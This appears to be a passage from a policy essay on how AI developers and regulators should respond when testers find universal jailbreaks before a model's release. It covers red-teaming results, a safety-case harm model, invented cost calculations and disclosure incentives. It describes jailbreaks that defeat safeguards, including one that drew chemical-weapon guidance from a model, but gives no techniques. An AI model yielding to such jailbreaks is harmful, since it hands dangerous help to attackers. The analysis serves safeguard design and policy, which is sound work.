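By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The report it published that month drew on two years of work, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). If a universal jailbreak always blocked release, none of those systems could have launched. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly warns that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". However, Anthropic was objecting to the recall of a model over a narrow jailbreak, so its argument applies less strongly to a rule about universal jailbreaks found before launch.

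A rule that requires only a verified fix would still allow some releases if the retest were limited. Testers could try the original technique and close variants for a fixed number of days. If they could also search for new jailbreaks and restart the retest whenever they found one, GPT-5.6 might never have launched, because UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round.

If red-teaming results could veto a release, the decision would also depend on who tested the model and when. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. UK AISI introduced its automated jailbreaking technique the next month, so the same defences could plausibly have passed in January and failed in February.

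Supporters of a veto can also reply that blocking public release doesn't mean abandoning the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and government agencies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits this limited release with giving defenders time to find exposed systems and strengthen critical infrastructure before Anthropic released a comparable model to the public.

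But restricting access also causes problems. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared being at a disadvantage, and that even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reportedly lacked access. It also mentioned a leak involving Mythos, which raised doubts about whether Anthropic could keep a restricted model secure. SecureBio calls the restricted release an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

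### Weighing a jailbreak against other evidence

Anthropic and CNAS both treat a jailbreak as one input, with the response depending on its severity. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find, then to catch successful attacks through monitoring. For Fable 5, it began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It admits that this is a real drawback with customers.

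If a release decision weighs everything together, a developer eager to launch can nearly always find enough reasons for release to outweigh the risks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a way to prevent this. The developer first sets a limit on expected harm. It then estimates how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's project and how many attackers would give up as a result. If the estimated harm is over the limit, it does not release the model.

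The central equation is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker needs answered, Q is how many the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time, in days, spent getting past the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. With safeguards, an attacker can still reach the same chance of success but has to work E(r) days longer.

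The equation shows why breadth matters so much. Imagine a project that needs 200 answers at five a day, or 40 days of work. If each answer requires its own jailbreak and costs an extra tenth of a day, the project takes 60 days. With a universal jailbreak that takes one day to find, it takes 41. If attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share who would keep going long enough is:

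- without safeguards: e^(−40/30) ≈ 26.4%
- with a separate jailbreak for each answer: e^(−60/30) ≈ 13.5%
- with one universal jailbreak: e^(−41/30) ≈ 25.5%

In this example, the safeguards halve the number of persistent attackers until someone finds a universal jailbreak, after which they deter almost nobody. The patience figure is invented; real ones would come from expert surveys. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly uncertain. They also warn that developers who make every estimate pessimistic risk "crying wolf" and burdening themselves needlessly.

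A jailbreak also matters more if the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. In one study, UK AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with models would have. Writing a protocol is still far from carrying it out, but a jailbreak that gives access to such help deserves much more weight than one that gives access to information a search engine already provides.

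### Patching and open weights

The best argument for releasing a model despite some remaining risk is that the developer can repair a hosted model later. Whether a repair comes in time depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, it took three months to exceed the risk limit, so a developer that responded within one month would stay under it. They add that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak enabled large-scale harm within days, and they leave that case as an open problem.

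Patching is a better argument for release in biology, where an attacker may need months of physical work, than in cybersecurity, where a jailbroken model might produce a working exploit in an afternoon. Blocking the jailbreak the next day would not take the exploit back. Monitoring should therefore count in favor of release only to the extent that it works faster than the attack. A developer could support its case by publishing how long it took to detect and block past jailbreaks.

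None of this applies to open-weight models, which the developer can't patch once people have downloaded them. Testers' failure to jailbreak an open-weight model should carry almost no weight, because an attacker can remove the safeguards. The release decision should depend on what the model can do without them. UK AISI has seen early evidence that removing dangerous material from the training data helps, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

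Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction on a hosted model stays useful. When DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 in April 2026, the company said the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer. If that gap held for dangerous abilities, restricting them in a hosted model would give defenders a few months.

### When a rival already offers the same help

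After GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in UK AISI's tests, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its restrictions on Mythos, since GPT-5.5 was already public. Anthropic used a similar comparison to defend Fable 5 in June.

This argument is partly right, because blocking help in one model protects few people if attackers can get identical help elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies' models have a similar jailbreak and only one company repairs its model, attackers move to the other two, so each company can truthfully say that its own repair would achieve little. If all three repaired their models, attackers would lose the help completely. The Decoder's comparison could equally have been a reason to restrict GPT-5.5.

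The argument is stronger when the rival is an open-weight model, because nobody can take back the copies. The developer of a hosted model could still fix it, and the better response is to press for that.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected models they can access. FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand, using defences that other developers already run. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. FAR.AI stresses that the standard is only a minimum, and a model could meet it and still be jailbroken by experts such as those at UK AISI.

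### Deciding access instead of release

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* supports much of the third view. It recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, since protections may differ across platforms and access tiers. Vetted researchers could have looser restrictions, with extra oversight to compensate. GovAI also recommends that developers reassess their safeguards after new findings, so a jailbreak could change one group's access without affecting other users.

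This approach reduces the burden on legitimate users, who make up the great majority. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that most use of AI in biology is legitimate, by scientists doing research or students learning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI did not let anyone outside its trusted access programme use the model to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chain exploits. Its outside cybersecurity advisers wanted many kinds of authorised research to stay open to all, as long as people worked on their own software, open-source code or lab systems and produced only defensive results such as tests and patches.

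A universal jailbreak can defeat the restriction that separates the access tiers. The public had no access to Mythos Preview, so jailbreaking a public product could not unlock it. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind classifiers, so anyone who gets past the classifiers effectively moves up a tier. Deciding who gets access to a product like Fable 5 therefore also means deciding whether its public safeguards are good enough for release.

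### A worked decision

Consider an invented case in which a tester finds a universal cyber jailbreak ten days before a hosted model's launch. The developer can repair the safeguards in time, but an independent retest would take two weeks longer. It makes these assumptions about the 12 weeks after the planned launch date:

- **Value to users:** full public access is worth $20 million a week.
- **Cost of a breach:** a working jailbreak would cause $100 million of harm a week for two weeks, until the developer blocked it, or $200 million in total.
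- **Quality of the repair:** there is a 40% chance that the technique or a close variant still works. Retesting, with further repairs if needed, reduces this to 10%.
- **Blocking the capability:** sending all exploit-related work to an older model costs users 15% of the value and leaves an 8% chance of a breach.
- **Limiting access:** serving only vetted organisations preserves a quarter of the value and leaves a 1% chance of a breach.

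The net value of each option is its value to users minus the chance of a breach times the cost of a breach, in millions of dollars:

- release on time: 12 × 20 − 0.40 × 200 = 160
- delay for a retest: 10 × 20 − 0.10 × 200 = 180
- release with the capability blocked: 12 × 20 × 0.85 − 0.08 × 200 = 188
- limit access: 12 × 20 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 200 = 58

Blocking the capability comes out slightly ahead, but changing one assumption at a time can make any of the four the best choice.

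| Assumption changed | Release on time | Delay for a retest | Block the capability | Limit access | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 180 | 188 | 58 | Block |
| The repair fails only 10% of the time, or 2.5% after a retest | 220 | 195 | 188 | 58 | Release |
| Blocking costs users 30% of the value | 160 | 180 | 152 | 58 | Delay |
| A breach costs $3 billion | −960 | −100 | −36 | 30 | Limit |

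The quality of the repair is the hardest of these numbers for a developer to judge alone. Releasing on time becomes the best choice once the chance of failure falls below about 26%, and a team under pressure to launch can easily persuade itself that the chance is that low. The harm from a breach depends on the capability behind the safeguards and on how quickly monitoring works. If the weights were open, attackers could remove the safeguards and nobody could patch them, so the harm would continue for all 12 weeks and releasing on time would again come to −960.

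The developer could also combine options by launching with the capability blocked, finishing the retest during the first two weeks, and then lifting the block. Even counting the full risk of both stages, this is worth 34 + 200 − 16 − 20 = 198, more than any single option under the original assumptions.

The weaker-rival argument lowers the breach cost that the developer counts. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway through a competitor's model, the developer can count only $40 million against itself, and releasing on time becomes the best option at $224 million. Its competitors can do the same calculation, and if they do, they will all release too.

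The choice also depends on who does the calculation. A developer that counted all the benefits but only a tenth of the harm, because others bear the rest, would value releasing on time at $232 million and choose it. This supports Hashim's view that developers should not decide alone. A limit on expected harm, as Clymer and colleagues propose, would also constrain the developer. Under the original assumptions, a $30 million limit would rule out releasing on time, which has an expected harm of $80 million, but allow the other three options.

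### What candour costs a developer

Transformer and The Decoder could criticise the release of GPT-5.5 in detail because OpenAI's card had disclosed the jailbreak and the unverified fix. A developer that wrote only that outside experts had tested its safeguards would have given them much less to criticise. Developers are also criticised for disclosing too little, as when Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, but that does less damage than a headline about broken safeguards.

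Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe two pressures on developers to say less about jailbreaks. Companies boast that their models withstood outside red-teaming, so admitting a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They may also fear lawsuits, because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. xAI may have been worried about liability, or nobody may have been checking the inbox.

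A strict veto on release whenever testers find a universal jailbreak could strengthen a developer's incentive to choose weak testers. Suppose a strong team has a 90% chance of finding one, a weak team has a 30% chance, and the resulting delay would cost $40 million. The expected cost is $36 million with the strong team and $12 million with the weak one, so the developer would save an expected $24 million by hiring the weak team. It could get a similar benefit by giving good testers less time or a narrower set of tasks. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for the testing as well as for the result.

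### Proposed remedies

Applying the same duties to every developer would remove much of the advantage of not disclosing results. Anthropic favours this. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. These positions are welcome, but companies don't always support stricter accountability. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. Unless a legal duty to disclose specified which facts to report, companies could meet it with carefully worded sentences that reveal very little.

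Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The main objection is that officials may use this power badly. Anthropic says the letter containing the June order against Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern. A statute could require officials to show their evidence, but they would still need enough technical staff to judge it within days.

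Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish how they grade jailbreaks and let independent experts hear appeals. Confidentiality agreements would still cover dangerous prompts and outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer run, they want a third-party clearinghouse to collect reports, alert every affected company and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. They base this idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. A tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the center.

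A store of working jailbreaks would tempt thieves, so the clearinghouse would need very good security. The published counts could also make the wrong companies look bad, because a developer that invites a thousand testers will usually have more jailbreaks on record than one that invites ten. Publishing the hours of testing next to the counts would reduce this problem.

Mowshowitz suggests that every leading developer should run every safety test that any of them runs, which would make it harder to leave out a test with embarrassing results. A reader replied that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into training data and become useless. Independent testers could keep the questions private and run them on every model, but developers would have to give them access before launch and enough time to finish.
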